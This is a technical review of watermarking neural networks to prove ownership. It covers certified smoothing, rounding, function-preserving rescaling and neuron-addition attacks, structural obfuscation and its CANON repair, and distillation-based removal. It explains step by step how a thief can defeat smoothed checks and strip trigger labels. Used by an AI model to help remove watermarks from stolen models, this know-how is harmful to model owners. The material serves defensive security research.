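The shortest change did the most damage to the watermark, and the longest did the least. Training with noise prepared the last network for exactly this kind of change, so the comparison between rows isn't fair, but it still rules out distance as a general measure of strength. The noisy copies keep the watermark but are probably useless as classifiers, because the network was never trained on ordinary images with noise in its weights.

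Within a single kind of attack, distance is still a rough guide to how much training the thief has done. Distance also determines where the guarantee holds, since no attack that stays within the certified radius can defeat the smoothed check.

### How far does rounding move the weights?

Rounding is a useful comparison because it is a routine change that needs no training data and is not aimed at the watermark. If the weights lie on a grid with spacing s after rounding, each error falls somewhere between −s/2 and s/2. Errors spread evenly over this range have a root-mean-square size of s/√12, so the L2 distance for d weights is

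s × √(d/12).

Rounding eleven million weights to a grid with spacing s moves the model a distance of about 957s, so a spacing of 0.001 stays just inside a certified radius of 1. The typical rounding error per weight is then about 0.0003, or 2% of a typical weight of 0.015.

Owners and thieves usually choose a number of bits rather than a grid spacing. Suppose the weights run from −0.1 to 0.1 and the grid divides this range evenly.

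| Bits per weight | Grid spacing | L2 distance, 11 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0008 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.0032 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.013 | 13 |

A certificate of radius 1 would cover the 8-bit version of this network but not the 6-bit one. The 4-bit version is nearly as far from the original as Jiang and colleagues' fine-tuned copy was from theirs, and more than six times as far as they had to move the weights to remove a watermark. If the weights spanned a wider range, the distances of the 8-, 6- and 4-bit versions from the original would grow in proportion.

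The direction of each rounding error depends on the last digits of a weight, so rounding should act much like a random change rather than systematically pushing the weights towards values where the watermark fails. Tests with real watermarks are consistent with this. The certified network of Bansal and colleagues still had a smoothed score of 100% after rounding, although its plain score fell by more than half.

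*Cert-LAS* reports a similar result far outside its certified region. For 860 million weights in the same range, 8-bit rounding would move the model by about 6.6, roughly 450 times the certified distance of 0.0148. All verification attempts still succeeded at 8 bits and after moderate pruning, which removes parts of the network. With 4-bit weights the success rate dropped markedly, but the pictures also deteriorated so much that *Cert-LAS* describes the model as unusable.

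The certified radius is far too cautious for rounding, but it may be about right for a thief who knows the triggers. Jiang and colleagues found that an ordinary watermark was gone at a distance of 2, and their certificate for a noise-trained one reaches 1.25. These figures come from different networks and different checks, so comparing them doesn't show how cautious the certificate is. But the first figure suggests that a proof covering every direction could not reach much beyond 2 for an ordinary network. An owner who wants a larger guaranteed radius has to train a different network.

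### What defending the ball achieves in practice

Supporters of the ball can reply that a proof against small changes at least rules out some of the easiest attacks. An insider who knows the triggers and has 1,000 ordinary images can remove an unprotected watermark in 1,000 gradient steps. If the watermark is certified, that insider has to move the weights further from the original, and the larger change could reduce the network's accuracy more.

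It isn't clear how much this hinders the insider, however. In the attack by Jiang and colleagues, R is a number the thief chooses, and raising it from 1 to 5 adds no computing time. The second term in the formula maintains accuracy at any distance. A certificate would make the attack harder only if useful unmarked networks outside the ball were hard to find, and it guarantees nothing about networks out there.

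Gan and colleagues justify the ball on more practical grounds. They agree that a limit on the thief's loss of accuracy would be a better threat model than a limit on distance, but reject it because nobody can describe the relation between weights and accuracy well enough to analyse it. They use the ball because most thieves start from the stolen weights, which probably limits how far they go, and because training against changes inside it made the watermark more resistant to real attacks.

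Their method trains the model to keep its watermark when the weights change. At each step, it uses the gradient to shift the weights in the direction that increases the error on the triggers fastest, by 2% of the length of the weight vector. It then computes an update that would reduce the trigger error at the shifted weights, and applies it to the weights as they were before the shift, together with an ordinary training step. The shift is only a single guess at the worst change in the ball, so the method provides no certificate.

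Gan and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks in six ways, including fine-tuning, pruning and the laundering attack by Aiken and colleagues. All the attacked copies kept at least 85% accuracy. The table gives the average trigger-set accuracy under the plain check after the six attacks. The noise-trained networks use the method of Bansal and colleagues.

| Triggers | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Training against the worst change |
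|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 40% | 31% | 90% |
| Noise pattern | 14% | 2% | 54% |
| Unrelated images | 24% | 8% | 94% |

The worst-case method worked against changes much larger than those it trained against. On Gan and colleagues' map, fine-tuning moved the weights by 0.14 of their length, seven times the training radius of 0.02. Even a training radius of 0.005 raised the average for text triggers from 40% to 71%. Ordinary accuracy fell by less than half a point on CIFAR-10 and by about 3 points on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

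But training against nearby changes doesn't always help. In the first version of the method, the average score for text triggers fell to 17%, well below the score with ordinary training. Gan and colleagues traced this to the normalization layers, which had computed their averages from trigger images during the repair step, whereas a thief fine-tunes on ordinary images. When they took the averages from ordinary images instead and kept the ball the same size, the score rose to 90%.

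Training with random noise, which makes the certificates possible, left the watermark weaker than ordinary training did in all nine combinations of dataset and trigger type that Gan and colleagues tested. This conflicts with Bansal and colleagues' finding that noise training makes a watermark more persistent even under the plain check. Gan and colleagues point out that the earlier tests used learning rates of only 0.001 and 0.0001, compared with 0.05 in their own. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the earlier tests used Adam, which moved the weights by about 20 in one epoch at a rate of 0.001.

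The difference may come from how the networks were trained. Gan and colleagues gave the noise-trained networks the same learning rates and weight penalty as the others, and these networks lost almost no ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the original experiments the watermark lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, so the noise may have had a weaker effect here. Gan and colleagues also left out smoothed verification, the only check to which the certificate applies, because they assumed an owner who could see only the network's outputs. For that owner, the uncertified method protected the watermark much better than noise training did.

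## What happens when the weights change but the function does not?

A thief can move a network's weights any distance without changing its answers by rewriting the network in an equivalent form. This takes no data and almost no computing time, whereas fine-tuning needs both to move the weights outside the certified ball. Plain verification gives the same result before and after the rewrite because it depends only on the network's answers. Smoothed verification adds noise to the weights, so its result can depend on which equivalent form the thief chose.

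### Rewriting a two-neuron network

A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Take a network with one input x and two such neurons. The first has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, and the second has −3 and −2. The output is

f(x) = 3 ReLU(2x) − 2 ReLU(−3x).

Only the first neuron is active when x is positive and only the second when x is negative, so f(x) = 6x everywhere. All the networks in this table compute 6x.

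| Version | First neuron (in, out) | Second neuron (in, out) | L2 distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 3 | −3, −2 | 0 |
| Neurons swapped | −3, −2 | 2, 3 | 10 |
| First neuron rescaled by 10 | 20, 0.3 | −3, −2 | 18.2 |
| First neuron rescaled by 1,000 | 2,000, 0.003 | −3, −2 | 1,998 |
| Two neurons added: (5, 7) and (5, −7) | 2, 3 | −3, −2 | undefined |

Rescaling preserves the function because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for any positive c, so dividing the outgoing weight by c cancels the change. Since c can be arbitrarily large, the rescaled weights can be arbitrarily far from the originals. The two added neurons always produce the same value, and their outgoing weights are 7 and −7, so their contributions to the output cancel.

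If the thief keeps the same number of neurons, swapping and rescaling are the only general ways to change the weights without changing the function. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) proved this for fully connected, convolutional and residual ReLU networks in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*. Their theorem covers only rules that work for every setting of the weights and are smooth in a technical sense, so a particular network may allow other changes. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, give the example of a neuron that computes ReLU(ax + b) with a = 0. It outputs zero whether b is 0 or −1, and no swap or rescaling turns one setting into the other.

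Other components allow other changes to the weights that leave the function the same. Batch normalization, which ResNet-18 uses after every convolutional layer, brings each signal to a standard average and spread. If a thief multiplies the weights just before it by a positive factor, batch normalization cancels that factor, so the thief doesn't have to compensate in the next layer.

### Reordering does not affect the smoothed score

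Let P be a reordering of the weights that swaps hidden neurons together with their connections, so that the trigger-set accuracy satisfies f(Pθ) = f(θ) for every θ. If G is Gaussian noise of equal strength on every weight, then

f(Pθ + G) = f(P(θ + P⁻¹G)) = f(θ + P⁻¹G),

and P⁻¹G has the same distribution as G, because shuffling independent noise values of equal strength changes nothing.

The noisy copies of the reordered network therefore have the same distribution of scores as those of the original, so the median and the votes are the same. A court does not have to work out how the thief shuffled the neurons. The certificate also covers a ball of the same radius around every reordering of the original, so a thief who shuffles the neurons and then changes the weights by less than ε is still caught. A convolutional layer with 512 interchangeable channels (the counterpart of neurons), as in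 the last stage of ResNet-18, has 512! possible orders, a number with 1,167 digits.

The same argument works for any rewrite that preserves distances between weight settings. Adding the same numbers to the final-layer weights of every class leaves the class probabilities unchanged, as Zhao and colleagues note. This shift can move the weights any distance without changing the smoothed score, because it doesn't matter whether the noise is added before or after the shift. In the attention layers of language models and image generators, a thief can multiply one weight matrix by any invertible matrix and undo the effect in another. The argument still holds if the multiplication is a pure rotation, because noise that is equal in every direction looks the same afterwards, but not if it also stretches the weights.

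*Cert-LAS* uses different noise levels for different layers, but reordering is still harmless because a swapped weight stays in its own layer, where the noise level is the same.

### Rescaling can reverse the smoothed vote

Suppose the two-neuron network has a single trigger, x = 1, and gives the owner's label if its output is positive. With σ = 1, a noisy copy gives that label if both weights of the first neuron stay positive, which happens with probability Φ(2)Φ(3), or 97.6%. The second neuron has little effect on this probability because it switches on at x = 1 in only about one copy in 740. The smoothed network therefore gives the owner's label, with a certified radius of about 2.

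The thief can now divide the first neuron's incoming weight by 100 and multiply its outgoing weight by 100, then do the same to the second neuron with a factor of 10,000. The first neuron's weights become 0.02 and 300, and the second's become −0.0003 and −20,000. The network still computes 6x, and the plain check still finds the owner's label.

Noise of strength 1 is much larger than these tiny incoming weights, so each neuron switches on in about half of the noisy copies. When the second neuron is on, its outgoing weight of −20,000 nearly always outweighs the first neuron's contribution. A copy gives the owner's label only if the first neuron is on and the second is off, which happens about 26% of the time. With a single trigger, the smoothed score therefore drops from 100% to zero, even though the function hasn't changed.

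This is consistent with the proof, because the rescaled weights lie far outside the certified ball. But it means a thief can leave the ball without changing what the model computes.

Batch normalization makes it even easier to change a real network's weights without changing its function. Nearly all of ResNet-18's eleven million weights are in convolutional layers followed by batch normalization. A thief can divide those weights by 10 and adjust the normalization layers' stored averages to keep the network's answers the same. Noise with σ = 1 is then ten times as strong relative to the weights. Training failed for Bansal and colleagues at a far lower level, so the noisy copies would presumably be useless for detecting the mark. *Cert-LAS* has the same weakness, because the owner fixes its noise levels in advance.

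Rescaling alone does not hide a copy from someone who also runs the plain check. But fine-tuning defeated the plain check on the certified CIFAR-10 network, leaving only the smoothed check to catch the copy. If the thief then rescaled that copy, the plain score would stay low and the smoothed score would probably collapse, so a court running both checks would miss it. This is a prediction from the arithmetic, not a measured result.

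### The same problem with flat minima

This dependence on scale had already come up in research on why neural networks work on new data. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that rescaling two neighbouring ReLU layers can make the error around a network as steep as one likes without changing the network's answer to any input. Steepness therefore cannot by itself explain how well a network works on new data, although a popular explanation was that good networks sit in flat regions of weight space, where the error hardly changes as the weights move.

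One of their proofs applies directly to certified balls. For any radius ε, we can shrink the first layer until its weight vector has length ε and enlarge the second layer to compensate. Setting the first layer to zero is then a change of length ε, and it produces a network that gives the same answer to every input, so it cannot reproduce a trigger set with varied labels. However robust the original watermark was, an equivalent network exists in which a change of length ε removes it.

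In the original two-neuron network, the smallest change that removes the owner's label under the plain check has size 2 and sets the first neuron's incoming weight to zero. In the thief's version, a change of about 0.0006 is enough. Raising the second neuron's incoming weight from −0.0003 to 0.0003 switches that neuron on, and its large outgoing weight then cancels the first neuron's contribution. If the owner rescales the first neuron before certifying the network, so that both its weights are √6 (about 2.45), removing the label takes a change of 2.45. This rescaling also raises the share of noisy copies with the owner's label to about 98.5%, which increases the certified radius from about 2.0 to 2.2.

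Batch normalization would let an owner report a much larger radius without protecting anything more. The owner could multiply the weights before a normalization layer by 1,000, use noise 1,000 times as strong there, and get a radius 1,000 times as large for changes to those weights. Dinh and colleagues made a similar point about weight normalization, a related technique that allows the same function to sit in an arbitrarily flat or steep region. A certified radius of 1 is hard to interpret unless the owner also reports how large the weights are.

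### Added neurons change the length of the list

L2 distance compares two lists of the same length, so it is undefined once the thief has added neurons. One remedy is to pad the original with neurons whose weights are all zero. Suppose the thief adds two neurons that each have an incoming weight of 5 and whose outgoing weights, 7 and −7, cancel. The new network is then √(5² + 5² + 7² + 7²), or about 12.2, from the padded original. Replacing 7 and −7 with 7,000 and −7,000 increases the distance to about 9,900 without changing the function.

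The owner's certificate covers the original network, not one that a thief has padded with extra neurons, and a court adds noise to the extra weights too. Suppose the thief adds two neurons, each with an incoming weight of 0 and an outgoing weight of −1,000. Without noise, they contribute nothing to the output. In a noisy copy, each neuron's incoming weight is positive half the time, and the neuron then usually subtracts hundreds from the output. Only about a quarter of the noisy copies still give the owner's label, so the smoothed vote goes against the owner.

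Even a neuron with all its weights at zero can change the output of a noisy copy. Whenever it is on, it adds the product of two random numbers. With σ = 1, a hundred such neurons would together add a random amount with a standard deviation of about 7, more than the network's true output of 6. An owner who wanted to cover wider copies by padding would therefore have to compute a new certificate for each width.

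### Marks at fixed positions in the weights

Marks that an owner reads directly from the weights are more fragile, because the owner looks for each bit at a particular position. In the method of Uchida and colleagues, the owner multiplies a list of averaged weights by a secret matrix. A thief who adds channels in the right place makes the list too long for the matrix, so the owner cannot multiply them. Reordering the channels keeps the list the same length but moves the weights to the wrong positions.

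*Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) tested nine published schemes that check a network's internals. Some read weights, some read the values that hidden neurons take on chosen inputs, and some use secret "passport" layers. The attack adds neurons that leave the output unchanged, then reorders and rescales neurons to make the additions hard to spot. It needs no training data and no knowledge of the watermark. Every network performed exactly as well after the attack as before, including the Uchida-marked network, which stayed at 91.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

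For eight of the nine schemes, the owner's software could no longer run because the sizes did not match. Yan and colleagues gave the owner a repair step, which deleted the neurons with the smallest weights until the sizes fitted. They put the schemes' error rates on a common scale, where anything above 50% means the mark is gone. In most cases the error passed 50% before the thief had added 5% extra neurons. One scheme stores its message in the pattern of deleted connections, and that message remained readable after the repair step, although the paper's summary counts all nine schemes as failures.

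They also considered an owner who knows exactly how the attack works, and who finds and merges neurons whose incoming weights are proportional. This removed the added neurons, but the scaled error was still between 52% and 62% because the owner did not know how the thief had rescaled the rest. Yan and colleagues argue that an owner who still has the original network can restore the order and scale by comparing it with the altered one.

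### CANON's repair and its 100% recovery rate

*Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a more thorough repair procedure called CANON. It runs test inputs through the suspect network and groups channels that switch on for the same inputs and have proportional outputs. If a group's combined effect on every later layer is close to zero, CANON deletes the group. Otherwise, it merges the group into one channel. It then rewrites all the later layers to match, which takes care in modern networks because several layers may use the same channels and separate branches may rejoin.

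Jiang, Yu and colleagues tested nine watermarking schemes on four types of image classifier, with the thief adding 20% or 50% extra channels to each layer. They report a recovery rate of 100%. The repaired networks were as accurate as before, and a repair usually took around ten seconds. CANON removed nothing from networks that nobody had attacked.

That figure depends on having the owner's original weights. After the repair, the procedure pairs each channel in the marked layers with the closest one in the original, allowing any order and, optionally, any positive scale. The match succeeded in every run, and the reported watermark scores depend on it. The paper also reports how each scheme's own reader did on the repaired weights without this matching. For eight of the nine schemes, the share of correct bits stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. The exception was RIGA, which reads its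 message with a small trained network. Its share of correct bits recovered to about 90% or more in the main tests.

In another experiment, the thief added neurons but did not deliberately reorder or rescale anything. When the added neurons were silent or cancelled each other out, seven of the nine readers recovered at least 93% of their bits without the original weights. When the thief split existing neurons into several parts, only RIGA's reader recovered that share. CANON can therefore remove the added neurons without the original weights, but it usually can't restore the order and scale that the readers depend on.

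If the owner can show that every channel in the marked layers matches one of theirs up to order and scale, that is already strong evidence of copying, and the watermark adds little. A watermark would be more useful when the match is imperfect, such as after fine-tuning, but all the attacks in these tests left the function unchanged. Fine-tuning would probably change the parts of a split neuron in different ways, so a test for exact proportionality might miss them. CANON also makes no changes across attention layers or layer normalization, which excludes much of a language model.

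### Could a standard form restore the smoothing certificate?

A court using smoothed verification needs to undo rescaling but doesn't need to restore the order of the neurons. A natural standard scale is the one that makes the whole weight vector as short as possible. For the first neuron in the example, both (2, 3) and (0.02, 300) become (2.45, 2.45). In a deep network the choices of scale interact, because one neuron's outgoing weights are the next layer's incoming ones. The shortest vector is still unique if every neuron has non-zero weights on both sides, because the squared length is strictly convex in the logarithms of the scales. Ordinary training already pushes networks towards this scale. Deng and colleagues point out that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, balances each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights.

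Let C(θ) be the standard form of the weights θ. The owner certifies C(θ) instead of θ, and the court converts the suspect's weights θ′ to C(θ′) before adding noise. The smoothing bound guarantees that the check succeeds whenever some ordering of the neurons in C(θ′) brings it closer than ε to C(θ). A copy whose neurons the thief has only reordered and rescaled is at distance zero, so it always passes.

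This guarantee measures distance between standard forms, which can differ a lot from the distance the thief moved the weights. Raising the first neuron's incoming weight by 0.1 in the original network moves the standard form by 0.09. In the thief's version, raising it from 0.02 to 0.03 moves the standard form by 0.78. The second change is smaller but alters the network's output more, since the network now computes 9x for positive inputs, so distance between standard forms is the more sensible measure. But using it does not enlarge the certified radius, and fine-tuning would still move most copies outside that radius.

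To claim such a certificate for a real network, the owner would have to prove that every equivalent copy has the same standard form, apart from the order of its neurons. The shortest-vector rule fails with batch normalization, because the weights before it can shrink towards zero without changing the function. The owner could fix the length of each channel's incoming weights instead. Attention layers would need another rule to undo stretching. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes networks designed to have fewer equivalent forms, for example by forcing some connections to stay at zero, but these designs would not solve the problem, because a thief can rewrite the stolen network as an ordinary one.

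Added neurons are the hardest part. CANON decides which channels to merge from a limited number of test inputs and a set of tolerances. Two channels that agree on those inputs may still differ on the triggers. And if a pair is just inside the tolerance, a tiny change to the weights can push it outside. CANON then keeps both channels, which changes the width of the standard form. A certificate would have to rule out such changes in width for every copy it covers, or guarantee a high enough score at both widths. Jiang, Yu and colleagues show that their repair works on the attacks they tried, which does not amount to a certificate.

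An owner might instead leave the suspect's weights alone and scale each neuron's noise, for example in proportion to the length of its incoming weights. Rescaling a neuron would then rescale its noise too, leaving the smoothed score unchanged. But this approach would need a different proof, because the half-space proof assumes that the noise has the same strength around the original and the altered copy. With eleven million weights, the length of a noise vector varies so little that a 0.1% difference in strength is enough to make the two noise distributions barely overlap. Scores measured around the original then give almost no information about scores around the copy.

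## Can a guarantee cover a copy that shares no weights with the original?

A thief can avoid using the original weights through distillation from scratch, which means training a new network from random starting weights to imitate the original's outputs. The thief needs only a way to query the original and some unlabelled inputs, and can choose a different architecture. If the two networks have different numbers of weights, there is no weight difference to measure, so a norm-ball certificate doesn't apply to the copy. If the architectures match, the distance can be measured but is large. Pautov, Bogdanov and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Robust Watermarking of Neural Networks*, distilled ResNet-34 classifiers and found the copies 45 to 55 away from the original on CIFAR-10 and about 82 away on CIFAR-100. By comparison, the certified radius for ResNet-18 is about 1.

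Bansal and colleagues call this the strongest removal attack and concede that their watermark resists it less well than the best earlier method. When Pautov and colleagues tested that watermark, the distilled copies matched 3% to 8% of the trigger labels on CIFAR-10 and 2% to 4% on CIFAR-100 under the plain check.

### Why the trigger labels stay behind

A classifier with two weights illustrates the problem. It scores an input by multiplying each coordinate by its weight and adding the results. Suppose every ordinary input has a second coordinate of zero, and the owner's trigger is (0, 1). Each training step adds a multiple of some training input to the weights, so training on ordinary inputs never changes the second weight.

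Suppose the watermarked weights are (2, 5), where ordinary inputs use only the first weight and the trigger uses only the second. A thief who fine-tunes a stolen copy on ordinary inputs can change the 2 but not the 5, so the trigger still works. A thief who starts from (0, 0) and trains a copy to imitate the original on ordinary inputs learns the 2 but leaves the second weight at 0. This copy matches the original on every ordinary input, but its output on the trigger favors no answer.

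In a real network, triggers and ordinary inputs share neurons, so they separate less cleanly, but the outcome is similar. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues, 2026) studied classifiers that store one long vector per class, with conventional networks for comparison. The thief had a fifth of the training data, and the watermark used 50 artificial triggers with random labels. After fine-tuning, the conventional networks still matched almost all 50 triggers on each of four datasets. New networks trained on the original's answers to the same inputs matched between 3 and 8 on average, about as many as guessing would. On MNIST, the new network agreed with the original on 98.5% of ordinary inputs but matched only 5 of the 50 triggers.

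*Neural Honeytrace* (2025) uses information theory to model how a watermark transfers to a copy. Its watermarking method aims to improve that transfer, but the theory also sets a limit. A copy trained only on the original's answers cannot contain more information about the watermark's secret labels than those answers do. If the labels are random and leave no trace in the answers to ordinary inputs, the copy can match them only by chance, and no proof can show that the mark survives. A guarantee for distilled copies therefore needs a mark that affects ordinary answers.

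### Early attacks by distillation

In 2019, Shafieinejad and colleagues simulated a thief who had half of the CIFAR-10 training images but not their true labels. The thief used the watermarked network to label the images, then trained a new network on those labels. Trigger-set accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 8% for text triggers, 3% for noise and 20% for abstract images, while ordinary accuracy fell by at most 3.7 percentage points. The attack took 17% to 47% longer than training the watermarked network had, but the thief did not have to label the data by hand.

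In a 2021 survey, Lukas and colleagues found that training a new network was the most effective kind of attack against most of the eleven schemes they tested. On CIFAR-10, a thief who started from a public network trained on other images needed about 5,000 unlabelled images instead of 20,000, and about 40% of the time it takes to train a network from scratch.

Two schemes withstood simple imitation. One trains the network to form similar internal representations of triggers and ordinary images, which should make it harder to copy the network without the mark, but it failed when the thief started from a public network. The other failed against adversarial training, in which the thief trains the copy on inputs altered to cause mistakes. According to the survey, a thief who cannot remove a mark using the original's architecture can also switch to a different architecture.

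### Choosing triggers that copies inherit

A distilled copy does inherit some of the original's mistakes. An independent network learns the true labels, while a copy learns the original's answers, including the wrong ones. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, searched for inputs that bring out this difference. They alter an ordinary image slightly so that the original misclassifies it, then score the result as

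(share of copies that give the original's label) × (1 − share of independent networks that give it).

They call an input with a high score conferrable, and use a set of such inputs as a fingerprint of the original network.

The owner has to train other networks to estimate the two shares. For CIFAR-10, Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum trained 18 distilled copies and 18 independent networks, used all 36 to guide the changes to each image, and kept the images that scored at least 0.95. Bansal and colleagues say the method requires 72 networks.

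The scores were nearly perfect on the networks that guided the search, but much lower on new ones. With the smallest image changes, new copies gave the original's label 85% of the time and new independent networks gave it 42% of the time, for a score of 0.49. The fingerprint still separated ten new copies from ten independent networks without error. On 100 classes of small ImageNet pictures, copies with four other architectures matched 76% to 99% of the labels, compared with 34% to 61% for independent networks.

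These results carry no guarantee for copies made in other ways. When the thief used adversarial training, the copies matched only 15% of the CIFAR-10 fingerprint, while innocent networks matched 50% or more. The copies were also slightly more accurate than the original (89.8% versus 89.3%). A thief with CIFAR-10 images could also remove the fingerprint by starting from a public network.

### A probability statement about random stand-ins

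Pautov and colleagues blend two photographs from different classes and keep the blend if the original assigns it to a third class. To predict what stolen copies will do, they add Gaussian noise with a total length of at most 40 to the original's weights, which gives them stand-ins without training extra networks. A blend becomes a trigger only if all the stand-ins, usually 64, give it the same label as the original.

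If all 64 sampled stand-ins agree, a standard confidence bound gives an agreement rate of at least 94% among all such stand-ins. By the paper's lemma, a random stand-in therefore matches at least that share of the trigger set on average. This result extends to stolen copies only if they have the same distribution as the stand-ins, so stealing the network would have to be equivalent to adding random noise to its weights.

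Real copies don't fit the assumption that a copy is a random point within a fixed distance of the original's weights. Every distilled copy whose distance Pautov and colleagues measured was more than 40 from the original, and a copy with another architecture has no position in this weight space. Even a copy within the fixed distance would not be random, because a thief can choose the direction of the change.

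Smoothing certificates use the same kind of noise to cover changes in every direction, but only over a much shorter distance. ResNet-34 has about 21 million weights, so noise of length 40 has a standard deviation of about 0.009 per weight. At that noise level, 94% agreement certifies a trigger's smoothed label only against changes of length up to about 0.014.

The lemma's confidence level is also low. With 100 triggers, each tested at 95% confidence, the lemma holds with a probability of at least 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. Stricter tests would raise that figure but would not correct for selection, because the owner keeps trying blends until 100 pass. If every blend had a true agreement rate of 90%, about one in 850 blends would still pass, and all 100 triggers would have true rates below the stated 94%. The owner could avoid both problems by measuring the finished trigger set on fresh stand-ins.

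Distilled copies often reproduced the trigger labels despite the gaps in the theory. This table gives the share that CIFAR-10 copies matched. The margin-based watermark is an earlier scheme that trains the network to keep its decision boundary away from the triggers.

| Method | Copy trained on probabilities | Copy trained on top labels | Copy trained on outputs and true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
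| Noise-trained watermark | 8% | 6% | 3% |
| Margin-based watermark | 82% | 51% | 73% |
| Blended photographs | 85% | 74% | 78% |

Copies with a different architecture, VGG11, matched 80% of the blended triggers. But independent networks of various designs, trained on the whole CIFAR-10 training set, matched 53% to 58%. An owner using the 30% threshold from earlier tests would have accused all of them. The threshold would have to be between about 58% and 74%.

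Pautov and colleagues suggest reducing false accusations by keeping only triggers on which networks outside the ball disagree with the original. This treats every network outside the ball as innocent, including the distilled copies, which were also outside it in the paper's measurements.

### Measuring distance in outputs

An owner could instead measure how much two networks' outputs differ. This works for any pair of architectures, and it avoids the problem of equivalent rewrites because two networks that compute the same function are at distance zero. However, it is difficult to decide which inputs to compare them on.

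If the owner measures distance on the triggers, a small distance means that the copy has kept the mark, which is what the certificate was supposed to prove. If the owner measures it on ordinary inputs, a copy can be very close to the original and still lose the mark, as the MNIST copy with 98.5% agreement did. Innocent networks can be just as close, since in the same experiments the watermarked MNIST network classified 99.1% of test images correctly and unmarked ones 99.2%, so they must have agreed on at least 98.3%. A region that covers the copy would probably cover these unmarked networks too, and a certificate for that region would then guarantee false accusations.

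The owner could put the mark in the answers to ordinary inputs. Suppose the original gives odd labels to a share q of ordinary inputs, and a copy disagrees with it on a share η. Even if every disagreement falls on a marked input, the copy still matches at least

1 − η/q

of the odd labels. If η is 1.5% and q is 5%, that is 70%. If q is 1%, the bound guarantees nothing. On the other three datasets that Poursiami and colleagues tested, copies of the conventional networks disagreed with the original on 7% to 9% of inputs, so the owner would have to give odd answers to an even larger share.

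A thief has good reason to make a copy that this bound doesn't cover, because the watermark's odd answers are mistakes and a copy without them is more useful. DAWN, one of the schemes in the survey by Lukas and colleagues, deliberately gives wrong labels to a small share of queries. In an attack tested in the survey, the thief queried the model with several cropped or flipped versions of each image and trained the copy on the average answer, which removed DAWN's watermark on CIFAR-10.

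### Certifying averages of outputs

A watermark hidden in averages does not require the model to give openly wrong answers. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (Karim, Feigl and colleagues, 2026) considers services that return an embedding, a list of numbers that describes an image. A thief can train a new network to reproduce these embeddings.

The owner scales each embedding u(x) to length 1 and averages the matrix u(x)u(x)ᵀ over a fixed set of images. Call the result Σ. Each secret bit k has its own secret matrix W_k, and the sign of

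s_k = trace(W_k Σ)

gives the bit. Training moves these scores away from zero in the right directions. If a score is 0.05 on the right side of zero and the copy's score can differ from it by at most 0.03, the copy must have the same bit. Karim and colleagues bound the difference using the change in Σ between the original and the copy.

In ten CIFAR-100 experiments, this bound certified 50 to 60 of the 64 bits in every copy trained on embeddings, more than the 46 correct bits needed to identify a copy. The watermark reduced the original's accuracy by 1.3 points.

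Averaging the scores across images before applying the bound was essential. If a copy's embeddings raise the score by 0.3 on one image and lower it by 0.3 on another, the average score doesn't change, but a bound based on the size of the difference on each image still has to allow for a change of 0.3. Bounds of this kind certified no bits in any of the copies.

The guarantee covers a network of any architecture if its Σ is close enough to the original's. But to tell whether a suspect network qualifies, the owner must measure its outputs on the chosen images, and could then read the bits directly. Karim and colleagues therefore say that the certificate explains why a mark survived, but does not promise that it will survive a class of attacks fixed in advance. A copy may not qualify even if it closely imitates the original on the thief's own images.

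A thief can also put a copy outside the guarantee without making it less useful. Rotating all the embeddings preserves the distances and angles between them, so they work just as well for finding similar images. In tests on the watermarked networks themselves, a rotation reduced detection from ten out of ten to zero. Since the chosen images are public, a thief could also change only the embeddings for those images.

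To detect copies trained to imitate a classifier's probabilities, Karim and colleagues hide the same bits in the classifier's logits, averaged over the images in each class. They detected this mark in all ten copies trained on probabilities, but could not certify any of the bits because their bound ignored cancellation between classes. The actual changes in the scores were small enough to leave 569 of the 640 bits safe.

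A certificate is harder still to obtain if it depends on logits rather than probabilities, because a thief's copy can match the original's probabilities closely while getting some logits badly wrong. If the original gives a class a probability of 0.0001, an error that makes the copy's logit for that class 10 too low adds less than 0.001 to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which this kind of distillation minimizes.

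Each mark transferred only to copies trained to imitate the output that carried it. In copies trained on probabilities, about half of the embedding bits were wrong, as expected from guessing, and the same was true of the logit bits in copies trained on embeddings. The marks failed to transfer in these cases even though the copies started from the same random weights as the original. In tests with four other architectures, Karim and colleagues detected the matching mark in 39 of 40 copies.

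Four of five standard removal attacks made the logit mark undetectable in all ten distilled copies and lowered their accuracy by 12 to 19 points. Copies of unmarked networks lost about as much accuracy under the same attacks, so the attacks themselves caused the loss. A gentler attack might remove the mark with less damage to accuracy.
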